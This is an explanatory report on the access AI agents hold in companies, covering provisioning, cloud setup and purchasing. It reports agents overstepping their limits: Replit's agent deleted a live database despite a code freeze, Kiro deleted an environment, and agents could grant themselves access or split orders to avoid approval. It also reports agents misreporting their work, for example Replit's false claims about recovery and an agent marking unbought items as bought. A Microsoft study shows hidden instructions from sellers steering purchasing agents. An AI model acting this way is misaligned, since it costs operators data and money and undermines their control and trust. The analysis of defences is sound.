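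The proof is weaker for shared agents because it requires only that *some* authorised person has delegated to the agent. Suppose Maria and Tom both delegate to one agent, and only Tom may read the folder that Maria asks about. The system checks only whether the agent may view the folder, so Maria's request passes because of Tom's delegation. Ibrahim and Li describe each session as running under a specific delegation, but their published rules link the session to the agent and the area, not to the person asking. A company could close the gap by giving each user a separate agent identity or by adding the requester to the check.

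The extra checking seems to add little delay. On simulated permissions for document sharing and workplace chat, with up to about 786,000 relations between users, agents and resources, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average roughly doubled in the largest tests, so some checks were much slower. The authors work at a Huawei research centre and generated the data themselves, so the results are better evidence of feasibility than of performance in a real company.

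### How the access accumulates

An agent that can read five systems probably started with access to one. Suppose the sales team asked for the first. Some months later, an administrator added two more because the support team wanted answers from them. The fourth was for a project that has since ended, and the manager who requested the fifth has left. Each addition had a reason, but no user now needs all five. Before removing the fourth, someone would have to check whether anything still depends on it, while leaving it connected causes no problem that anyone notices.

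A second Wing article in The Hacker News calls this access drift and adds that shared agents often have no clear owner. It gives no measurements, so it is unknown how many agents accumulate access or how fast. The mechanism is plausible, because employees who change jobs keep old rights in much the same way. A new sponsor of an agent with access to five systems may not know why it needs the two added most recently.

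A vendor can also extend access to other companies. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three new subprocessors (outside companies that process customers' data on a vendor's behalf) for services that include Drift, among them 1Mind and the chatbot company Ada. Which data each receives depends on how a customer uses the product. A customer who approved the connection to Salesforce a year earlier does not go through the approval screen again when the vendor adds subprocessors.

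### The Salesloft Drift incident

In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that had connected Drift to their other systems. Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The tokens let the intruders query support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. Google judged that they mainly wanted passwords and keys that people had left in this data.

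Besides the Salesforce tokens, the intruders had tokens from an integration called Drift Email, which they used on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had set up to work with Drift, not to anyone else's mail in the same company.

A connection that looks minor can expose sensitive data, as it did at Cloudflare. The company used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact it, and had linked the chatbot to the Salesforce system where it keeps customer support cases. The chatbot had little obvious need to read years of other customers' cases in order to take down a visitor's question. The intruders took the text of those cases, including contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had presumably pasted in while asking for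 help. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Other companies' losses varied with what they had connected. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) lists mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic case data. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but one email account was exposed through Drift Email. Sophos (2025) said that using Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce greatly reduced the risk to its customer data. Its Secureworks business had removed Drift that April. These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reason to play down their losses, but they are consistent with a token giving access only to the systems a company has connected.

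In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google's Austin Larsen puts the number of "potentially impacted" organisations at more than 700, while Salesforce refers to a "small number of customers". Both can be true, because Larsen was counting companies that might have lost data and Salesforce has many customers. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both put the total in the hundreds, which is the safest figure to use.

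The intruders used the tokens directly, as they could have with tokens from an ordinary program. No model's decision played any part in the reported thefts, although CyberScoop's headline calls Drift an AI agent. The incident is therefore evidence about the access that companies give to agents, not about how agents behave. It also weakens one of Wing's arguments. Wing ranks a company's own shared agents as the greatest risk, partly because responsibility for a vendor's agent is usually well understood. Responsibility for Drift was clear, yet hundreds of companies still lost data through it.

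On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The two companies notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the intruders copied its cases. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders also had Drift Email tokens. It then revoked those tokens and disabled the integration with Workspace. Salesforce also disabled every Salesloft integration as a precaution. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, it restored all but Drift on 7 September. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

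Salesloft ended the OAuth connections by replacing its own client keys, which invalidated every affected token without any action by customers. But customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to revoke the key in each application themselves.

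## Agents that create accounts, grant access and set up systems

In an article for The Hacker News, Wing Security gives two examples of agents with administrator access. One is an HR agent that grants and removes access across business applications, private networks and cloud platforms. The other approves change requests, reconfigures live systems and records its own actions in ServiceNow. Wing names no company that runs either agent and reports no results, so the examples only show which rights a company might combine in one agent.

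### One access request

Suppose an agent handles this IT help desk ticket from Maria Lopez, a salesperson whose hospital customers keep asking about their bills: "I need billing access so I can answer questions about invoices." Company policy lets sales staff view invoices if their manager agrees, but only finance staff may change them.

| Step | Who did it before | What the agent does | Right the agent needs |
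|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Help desk clerk | Reads the request and works out what Maria wants | Read and update tickets |
| Identity check | Help desk clerk | Matches the sign-in behind the ticket to Maria's directory record and finds her manager | Read the directory |
| Policy lookup | Directory administrator | Finds the rule on invoices and picks the group "invoice-viewers" | Read the policy and the list of groups |
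| Approval | Maria's manager | Asks the manager, or decides itself if the company allows that | Send approval requests, or approve them |
| Account creation | Directory administrator, then the provisioning program | Adds Maria to the group, after which the program creates her account through SCIM | Change group membership |
| Log entry | The systems themselves, and the clerk who closed the ticket | Writes the reason in the ticket and closes it | Update tickets, but not the systems' own logs |

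The provisioning program already created accounts, so the agent mainly replaces the people who decided what Maria meant by "billing access" and whether she should have it. If the agent misreads her request, the program will still create a valid account, but with the wrong rights.

The identity check should use the sign-in, because anyone can type "this is Maria's manager" into a ticket. If the manager tells the agent "yes" and the agent records the decision, the directory has only the agent's record of the approval. It is also safer, then, for the manager to approve in a system that the agent can read but not change.

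The provisioning program then sends the billing system a SCIM request, shortened here:

```json
{
  "schemas": ["urn:ietf:params:scim:schemas:core:2.0:User"],
  "userName": "maria.lopez",
  "active": true,
  "roles": [{ "value": "invoice-viewer" }]
}
```

The billing system checks the program's token, creates the account and returns an identifier for it. When Maria leaves, another request sets "active" to false. A request with the role "billing-administrator" would be just as valid. SCIM's standard user record has no field for an approval, so the billing system can't check from the request whether her manager agreed.

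The harm a mistake can do depends on what the agent can change. An agent that can only add people to a few existing groups may pick the wrong group, but the provisioning program still limits what each group receives. An agent that holds the SCIM token may be able to create any account and give it any role the billing system offers.

### Setting up cloud infrastructure

Companies rent servers, databases and networks from cloud providers and set them up through the providers' APIs. Suppose a developer wants a server for testing a new invoicing program. An infrastructure engineer used to read the request, choose a size, write the configuration and run it. An agent can now do all of this. It needs the right to create the server, connect it to a network and attach an identity, which is the account whose permissions the programs on the server will use. The provider's log records the agent's API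 calls under whatever credentials it used.

Attaching the identity is the riskiest of these steps. The test server may need to read only one folder of sample invoices, but if the agent attaches the identity that the live invoicing program uses, programs on the test server can read real customers' invoices. The agent can read them too if it can run commands there.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud both require a separate permission to attach an identity to a new resource. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, note that AWS distinguishes permission to launch a server from permission to pass it a particular role. Google Cloud requires permission to impersonate a service account before anyone can attach it to a resource. A company can therefore let an agent create servers freely but attach only a harmless identity to them. The company loses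 that protection if it gives the agent an engineer's full permissions.

### How an agent can enlarge its own access

A provisioning agent gives people or programs new access, which they usually keep until somebody removes it, whereas a procurement agent buys things for the company, such as laptops.

An agent that can grant access may be able to grant it to itself. Suppose an agent can read tickets and change who belongs to certain groups, and those groups carry the rights to view and change invoices. A review of the agent's current rights would show no access to invoices, but the agent can get that access by adding itself to the groups. If one of the groups also carries the right to edit roles, the agent can gain further rights and may be able to reach everything in the system. A review of a provisioning agent therefore has to cover the rights it can grant as well as those it already has.

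The agent could do this without a malicious goal. For example, someone might ask it to find a missing invoice, and the billing system might deny it access. It could complete the task by adding itself to the "invoice-viewers" group, and the directory would log a valid change by an authorised account. It could also create a second account, or another agent, with the rights it lacks. That might be harder to undo, because disabling the original agent would not disable the new account or agent.

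Human administrators have long been able to expand their own access too, which is one reason for separation of duties. The rule fails if the same agent requests and approves a change. Wing's change-management agent approves requests, makes the changes and writes the log, so one bad decision can pass through all three stages without an independent check.

Dividing the work between two agents helps only if neither can change the other's permissions or instructions. Even then, the same misleading ticket may fool both if they use the same model. A manager is a more independent check, but adds little if she approves every request without reading it.

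The intersection rule that prevents the confused deputy problem would block Maria's request, so the company has to check the access that results from the agent's work.

### A proposed check on acquired resources

Zhu and Wang, who work at the company Accentrust, proposed such a check in September 2026 for cases where a permitted call returns a resource with rights nobody has examined. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated server that can only read data. The price is within budget, the agent has permission to place the order and the receipt is genuine, but the server comes with an administrator credential and access to outside networks. A system that checks only the transaction would let the agent use the server.

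Budgets also miss other cases. An agent limited to one free worker could register under four names and get four. It could also get a refund for a service whose credential still works and spend the money on a second service.

Zhu and Wang divide the acquisition into six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent states what it wants to acquire and for which task.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside the money or quota.
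3. **Dispatch.** The system sends the order to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, receives the result and keeps any credentials away from the agent.
5. **Resolve.** The broker establishes the resource's actual rights from the provider's records, not from the product description. If it can't determine one of them, it must assume the most that the evidence allows or keep the resource in quarantine.
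6. **Activate.** The broker compares those rights with the task's limits and with everything the agent already holds. If they pass, the agent gets a reference to the resource that works only through the broker.

The broker checks again each time the agent uses the resource and issues a permit for that one action. If an administrator changes the policy in the meantime, the old permit stops working.

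The comparison in the last step covers combinations of rights. Suppose a company lets an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but never both. For a set of active rights S, the rule gives:

- safe({read}) = true
- safe({publish}) = true
- safe({read, publish}) = false

Checking each new right separately would allow both. Zhu and Wang also require every rule to be "downward closed", meaning that any subset of a safe set of rights is also safe. An administrator can then withdraw access without breaking a safety rule. The broker counts everything under the same controller together, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by using a new name.

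The paper proves eight safety properties under eleven assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every acquisition and every protected use passes through the broker. If an agent can open its own network connection to a provider, the proof doesn't cover what it acquires there. The design also handles only a finite list of registered resource types, because whether some sequence of permitted steps could ever give a user a particular right is undecidable in general. No program can answer that question correctly for every possible set of rules.

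The main test used 60 constructed cases across five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The check accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at use. Six narrower checks, such as those that looked only at the amount spent or only at the OAuth scope, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang built the cases to pass those narrower checks, and they say the result is not a failure rate for real payment or OAuth systems.

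They also tried the idea with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Gemini, sent scripted requests, and no model chose the actions. Both harmless runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorised container. In a separate timing test on one Apple computer, a complete sequence took a median of about 2 milliseconds, excluding storage, network and provider delays.

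The tests show that the software follows its own rules in the cases the authors thought of. The tests did not involve a cloud provider or any company's live systems. Getting the necessary facts may be the harder problem in practice. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 such facts in each of 32 public items, most of which came from protocols for agent payments, commerce and communication. The fact was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations. A company would have to get most of the information from each provider or work it out itself.

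### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform showed how an intruder could use an agent to create more access. ServiceNow's AI agents can carry out some of the requests that companies manage in its software. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which specialises in securing such software, reported the flaw in October 2025. According to MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), it could let someone who had not signed in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The record rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

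Costello told TechInformed that in his demonstration he created a new user with administrator permissions. An intruder could have used that account to get into the platform, and ending the impersonation alone would not have removed the account. The damage an intruder could do also depended on which other agents the company had built, since each one gave the intruder more actions to use.

Costello said that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because the company gave them the agent involved by default. The MITRE record is narrower and lists particular versions of two applications. Costello also warned that the agent's conversation log did not show whether somebody had impersonated the user. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

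A real administrator with the same rights could have created the same account, because creating users is part of the job. The platform failed to establish who was making the request, and nothing in these reports suggests that the model misunderstood an instruction. Zhu and Wang's check might have quarantined the new account, but only if the company had given the agent narrower limits than the administrator it was serving.

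On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow patched the flaw on most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who run their own (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw became public in January 2026. ServiceNow said it was not aware of anyone exploiting it against customers, according to a statement quoted by Red Hot Cyber. The US cyber-security agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 January.

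Those statements cover only the period up to disclosure. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* points out that criminals often start using a flaw after the fix appears, because some companies are slow to install it. A different ServiceNow flaw, patched the following June, was used to query some customers' data. ServiceNow told SecurityWeek that it attributed this activity to security researchers.

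### The Replit database deletion

Replit is a service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted the application's live database. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the live system, and SaaStr says the agent was warned eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had direct access to the live database because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr admits it had not realised this, and says it was impossible to enforce a real freeze on Replit at the time.

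A developer with the same access could have run the same destructive commands, and developers do delete live databases by mistake, especially when test and live data are in the same place. But a developer who had read eleven warnings would probably have stopped to ask. The shared database made the deletion possible, and the agent carried it out despite the freeze because it failed to follow instructions.

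Fortune (2025) reports that the agent "admitted" to panicking when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its actions can be plausible without being accurate. Two of the agent's other statements to Lemkin were wrong. One was that it had destroyed months of work, though SaaStr describes nine days of building. The other was that he could not restore the data, which he then did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget. That may explain the false statement about recovery, but not the deletion.

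Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps using the development database after the user publishes an application. A mistaken command in the editor therefore does not directly change the live data, which makes this a stronger safeguard than another warning. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, since a user could presumably leave it and let the agent make changes again.

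### The AWS interruption and Kiro

AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, which became public in February 2026. Oso's chief executive attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the outage told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that the agent itself chose to delete the environment, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

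The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. It said the engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally have required it.

Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the interruption and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which it calls brief without saying how long it lasted. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

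Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. The Financial Times's sources say the agent made that choice. The two accounts are largely compatible, since excessive permissions made the deletion possible and the agent then carried it out. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published statements include no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

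The sources also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer, contributed to one. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower Amazon statement that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The narrower statement leaves open the possibility of an internal failure, but the December interruption is better supported.

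After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This seems to me to fit the explanation of user error quite well, because a second reviewer can catch a mistake by an engineer or an agent, though The Decoder thinks the two fit together poorly. Kiro's authorisation prompt does not provide the same protection, because the engineer who gave Kiro the task can also approve its action. Zhu and Wang's check would not have helped much either, because it controls the use of newly acquired resources and the agent already had permission to delete this environment.

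## Agents that buy for a business

A company can usually delete an account that an agent created by mistake, but it may not be able to cancel a mistaken order, because the supplier may have a binding contract and may already have shipped the goods. To prevent bad orders, purchasing departments rely on separation of duties, which means dividing each purchase among several people.

### From request to payment

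Suppose Maria Lopez's office needs 40 headsets. She files a requisition, an internal request to buy something. A buyer chooses a supplier from the company's approved list, negotiates a price of $60 each and sends a purchase order for $2,400. The warehouse records what arrives. An accounts clerk then compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, which is called three-way matching. If they agree, the finance department pays. If 38 headsets arrive and the supplier bills for 40, the clerk should hold up the invoice, which is $120 too high.

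| Step | System | Right needed | How far agents go (2025–26 evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Purchasing software | Create a request | Suggest, or complete it by a vendor's account |
| Choice of supplier | Supplier records, the web | Read the records, perhaps add a supplier | Suggest, or complete it by a vendor's account |
| Negotiation | Negotiation software, contract files | Make and accept offers | Complete it for routine terms, otherwise prepare it |
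| Order | Purchasing software | Issue a purchase order | Complete it in experiments and by a vendor's account |
| Receipt | Stock records | Record a delivery | Little evidence, and people still handle the goods |
| Invoice match | Accounting software | Read all three documents, clear the invoice | Mostly consultants' designs |
| Payment | Accounting software, the bank | Release money | Complete it in small experiments |

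Products differ most at the requisition stage. Oracle's *AI Agent* describes a "Procurement Policy Advisor" that answers an employee's questions about company policy while she fills in the form, but leaves the decisions to her. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* describes agents that turn a plain request into a complete requisition, check it against policy, find a supplier, negotiate and issue the purchase order in less than a day. Indirect procurement means buying what a company uses itself, such as headsets, rather than what it sells. The page is an advertisement for Pactum's own agents. It quotes one named customer, the British arm of the waste and water company SUEZ, as saying that days of manual review were cut to minutes.

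The large purchasing suites are moving the same way. EY's *Transforming procurement with the adoption of agentic AI* names GEP, Zycus, Coupa, SAP Ariba and ServiceNow as companies investing in AI for the whole process. We cannot infer from this investment how many of their customers let an agent place an order. On a page published by SAP, a consultant from the Hackett Group expects agents to take over data entry and forms and to suggest strategies for negotiating with major suppliers, which is mostly preparatory work. Oliver Wyman's *How agentic AI can transform procurement* claims that standard tasks can already run from start to finish within set limits, but consultancies earn money from such projects.

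There is the least evidence of agents being used in the later steps of purchasing. Deloitte's purchasing framework includes a group of agents for invoicing and payments, but it is a plan and does not show that any company pays its suppliers this way.

### Negotiation at Walmart and elsewhere

Companies have the longest record of letting software act alone in negotiation. Walmart tried Pactum's chatbot on small suppliers, such as those providing shopping carts and fleet services, whose standard contracts buyers rarely had time to negotiate. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises the results from a Harvard Business Review article. In a three-month pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved. The agreement rate rose to 68% when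 Walmart extended the system to more suppliers.

These figures predate the current generation of language models, so they are better evidence that suppliers will bargain with a machine than of what today's agents can do. The later figures come from Pactum, which said in 2023 that its technology had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and save 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

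One of the pilot's results has changed as people repeated it. Talking Logistics reports that Walmart extended its payment terms *to* an average of 35 days, whereas Pactum advertises an average extension *of* 35 days. If Walmart used to pay a supplier after 10 days, it would now pay after 35 days under the first version and 45 under the second.

The reported share of suppliers who preferred the chatbot to a person also varies. Fox Business gives about 75%, Procurement Magazine (2026) gives 80% in an interview feature about Pactum, and Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* gives 82% for a campaign to standardise payment terms. All three figures probably describe satisfied suppliers accurately, but they depend on who answered, and the third or so of suppliers who did not reach a deal may have liked the chatbot less.

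Pactum now claims more than 50 large customers and $55 billion of spending through its software, which doesn't mean that agents committed that amount. It says Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations, one of which saved $65,000 with no buyer involved. One page on its site gives typical cost reductions of 1 to 7%, and another gives an average saving of 11% when suppliers compete. The two figures may describe different purchases. Neither page compares the savings with what a company's own buyers would have got, and a company would need that comparison to estimate its likely saving.

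Independent researchers confirm that AI agents close some deals without human approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart does this for replenishment terms on frequently bought, low-margin items. At the shipping company Maersk, the software negotiates but an expert approves the final agreement. A utilities company uses a more limited system, which identifies contracts due for renewal and drafts new ones but does not send them.

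Revilla and Saenz also say that European rules on data protection and AI bar a system from sending contracts to suppliers without human approval. This seems too broad to me, because they say the rules aim especially at decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare, and an order for shopping carts is very different from those.

Pactum's customers keep control mainly by making decisions in advance. According to Pactum, the purchasing team sets the strategy and financial limits before the software contacts any supplier, and every negotiation stays within them. This is a real control, but it differs from human approval of individual deals, and its value depends on whether the limits cover what the agent might do.

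### The purchasing agent in the joint guidance

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with inadequate limits. A company lets the agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and stored contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output without checking it.

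An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the tool, the attacker uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off and the logs look normal, because the requests come from a trusted agent. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

Three-way matching might not catch the fraud either. If the attacker changes the headset price from $60 to $90 in both the contract and the purchase order, an invoice for $3,600 will match the order and the 40 headsets in the warehouse. The check works only if the person or program that can change the price cannot also approve the payment.

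The agencies recommend several controls that would help here:

- Apply least privilege, and issue credentials for sensitive actions only when the agent needs them.
- Check its permissions at every request, not once at the start.
- Give reading, planning and acting to separate agents, and don't let any agent change its own permissions.
- Require a person's approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and let the system's designers or operators decide which actions those are.
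- Keep agents from writing to the logs.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and for high stakes they want a person's approval as well. They also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Approving payments probably doesn't qualify, so a company that followed the advice strictly would not build this agent. It could still let an agent draft orders or follow up on late deliveries.

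### What a spending limit catches

Many companies already let a buyer place small orders without approval, and they can give an agent the same allowance. If the limit is $5,000 per order, the agent could place 30 orders of $4,900 each and commit the company to spending $147,000 without anyone's approval.

Employees sometimes split a large purchase to avoid asking for approval, and an agent that gets a refusal for one big order may try smaller ones. An agent may also get around the approval rule without trying to, if it loses track of what it has bought or if 30 employees each ask it for something.

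The company can also limit the agent to $10,000 per supplier per quarter, $15,000 per day, and $50,000 per quarter in total. The table shows how much the agent commits before each limit stops it, if all the orders fall within one quarter.

| How the agent spreads the 30 orders | $5,000 per order | $10,000 per supplier | $15,000 per day | $50,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one day | $147,000 | $9,800 | $14,700 | $49,000 |
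| One supplier, one order a day | $147,000 | $9,800 | $147,000 | $49,000 |
| 30 suppliers, one day | $147,000 | $147,000 | $14,700 | $49,000 |
| 30 suppliers, one order a day | $147,000 | $147,000 | $147,000 | $49,000 |

Only the cumulative limit catches all four patterns, but it acts late. The other two stop the agent sooner in the cases they cover, so a company has reason to use all three.

The system should count an order when the agent places it, because the agent may have placed all 30 by the time the first invoice arrives. It should count all agents working for the same department together; otherwise, two agents will have $100,000 between them. A subscription at $400 a month for three years should count as $14,400, even though the first payment is far below $5,000. The purchasing software has to enforce the limits, because an instruction to the agent can fail, as the code freeze at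 Replit did.

Spending limits don't prevent all waste. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm in 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. The limits above might not have stopped this, but a rule of one order per supplier per day would have. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders elsewhere.

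A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from buying cheap goods that the business can't use, either. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Both orders were probably cheap. The staff caught the mistakes because they knew the kitchen, and they put the odd purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

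### Project Vend

The café grew out of an earlier experiment. In 2025 Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to have an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, write to wholesalers, keep notes, talk to customers in the company's chat system and change prices. It decided what to stock and when to reorder.

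Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers. But it was poor at deciding whether a purchase made sense. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost, which caused its steepest loss. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

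The first phase tested little of the ordinary dealing between buyer and supplier. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the email tool could not send real messages, so no outside supplier could overcharge Claudius, deliver late or send a false invoice.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and use a browser to compare suppliers. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required checks one of its most effective changes, but it made several at once, so their separate effect is uncertain.

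Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay, so that the agent would always have to check with a person before buying. The improved results therefore come from an agent that prepares purchases for a person to complete.

The second phase also tested whether one agent can supervise another. Anthropic added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Both agents welcomed an employee's proposal to lock in a January price for 400 pounds of onions. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

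Anthropic attributes the poor supervision partly to the two agents running on the same model and so sharing its blind spots. This is a reason not to rely on approval by several agents, which the six agencies suggest when stakes are moderate, unless the agents have different blind spots. A fixed rule against selling below cost would have prevented losses on the cubes better than review by a second agent running the same model.

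Andon Labs has since given agents more freedom. Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop, has a corporate credit card, a phone number, email and internet access, according to Blooloop. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson now says he doesn't think humans can do much better at the vending business.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. This suggests some caution for purchasing departments, which would face the same trouble every day because they handle many requests at once. If the purchasing software keeps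 the record of orders and the agent can only read it, the agent cannot mark an item as bought when no order exists.

The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by early May, about three weeks after opening, and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). These are single small businesses with no human-run shop to compare them with, so they are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes agents make than for estimating how often agents make them.

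### Agents on both sides of a deal

Suppliers are beginning to use agents as well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold for the company's employees in a week-long marketplace. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The deals averaged about $22 and were between colleagues, who had little reason to cheat one another.

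Microsoft researchers built a harsher test in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer agent had a request, such as a meal with certain dishes and features, and had to search for businesses, ask them for offers and pay for one. The researchers knew which businesses met each request and at what price, so they could calculate how good each choice was.

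In the study, agents tended to accept the first adequate offer. Businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. Showing an agent more businesses did not reliably help, because most models contacted only a few of them and some chose worse from a longer list.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the buyers, using methods that ranged from false credentials and invented reviews to hidden instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers under the strongest attacks. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for judging an agent that a company would buy today.

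A real purchasing department has protections that this market lacked. It buys from approved suppliers, knows their past performance and can withhold payment for bad goods. The agent's preference for the first offer is still a concern, because an approved supplier can also answer first and charge more. A company can remove most of the advantage of answering first by making the agent wait until a deadline and compare all the bids together. Hidden instructions are a danger wherever the agent reads a supplier's documents, even if the supplier is approved, because a criminal could take over the supplier's email account.

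### When an agent's order binds the company

In the United States, a company whose agent orders the wrong thing has a weak argument if it tells the supplier that no person agreed to the order. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act defines an electronic agent as any automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review, which is broad enough to include a language model.

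Section 14 removes one objection, but the rest of contract law still applies. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from their conduct. There must be an offer and an acceptance. The order must also be attributable to the company, and the Act's official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the party concerned.

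The Act's rule about mistakes mainly protects people who deal with somebody else's program. A person who types 400 instead of 40 into a supplier's ordering system may be able to cancel the order if the system gave no chance to correct the error. The rule does not give the same protection to a company whose own agent made the mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Between the parties to a contract, it attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure they have agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional rule, which countries can choose to include, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party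 knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose Maria's office has 45 staff and its agent orders 4,000 headsets from a supplier that knows the office well. Under the optional rule, the company could argue that the supplier should have realised something was wrong. The 30 orders of $4,900 are harder for the company to dispute, because each looks normal and a supplier that received one of them had no reason to doubt it. The company would probably owe the full $147,000, because the suppliers didn't know about its internal limit.

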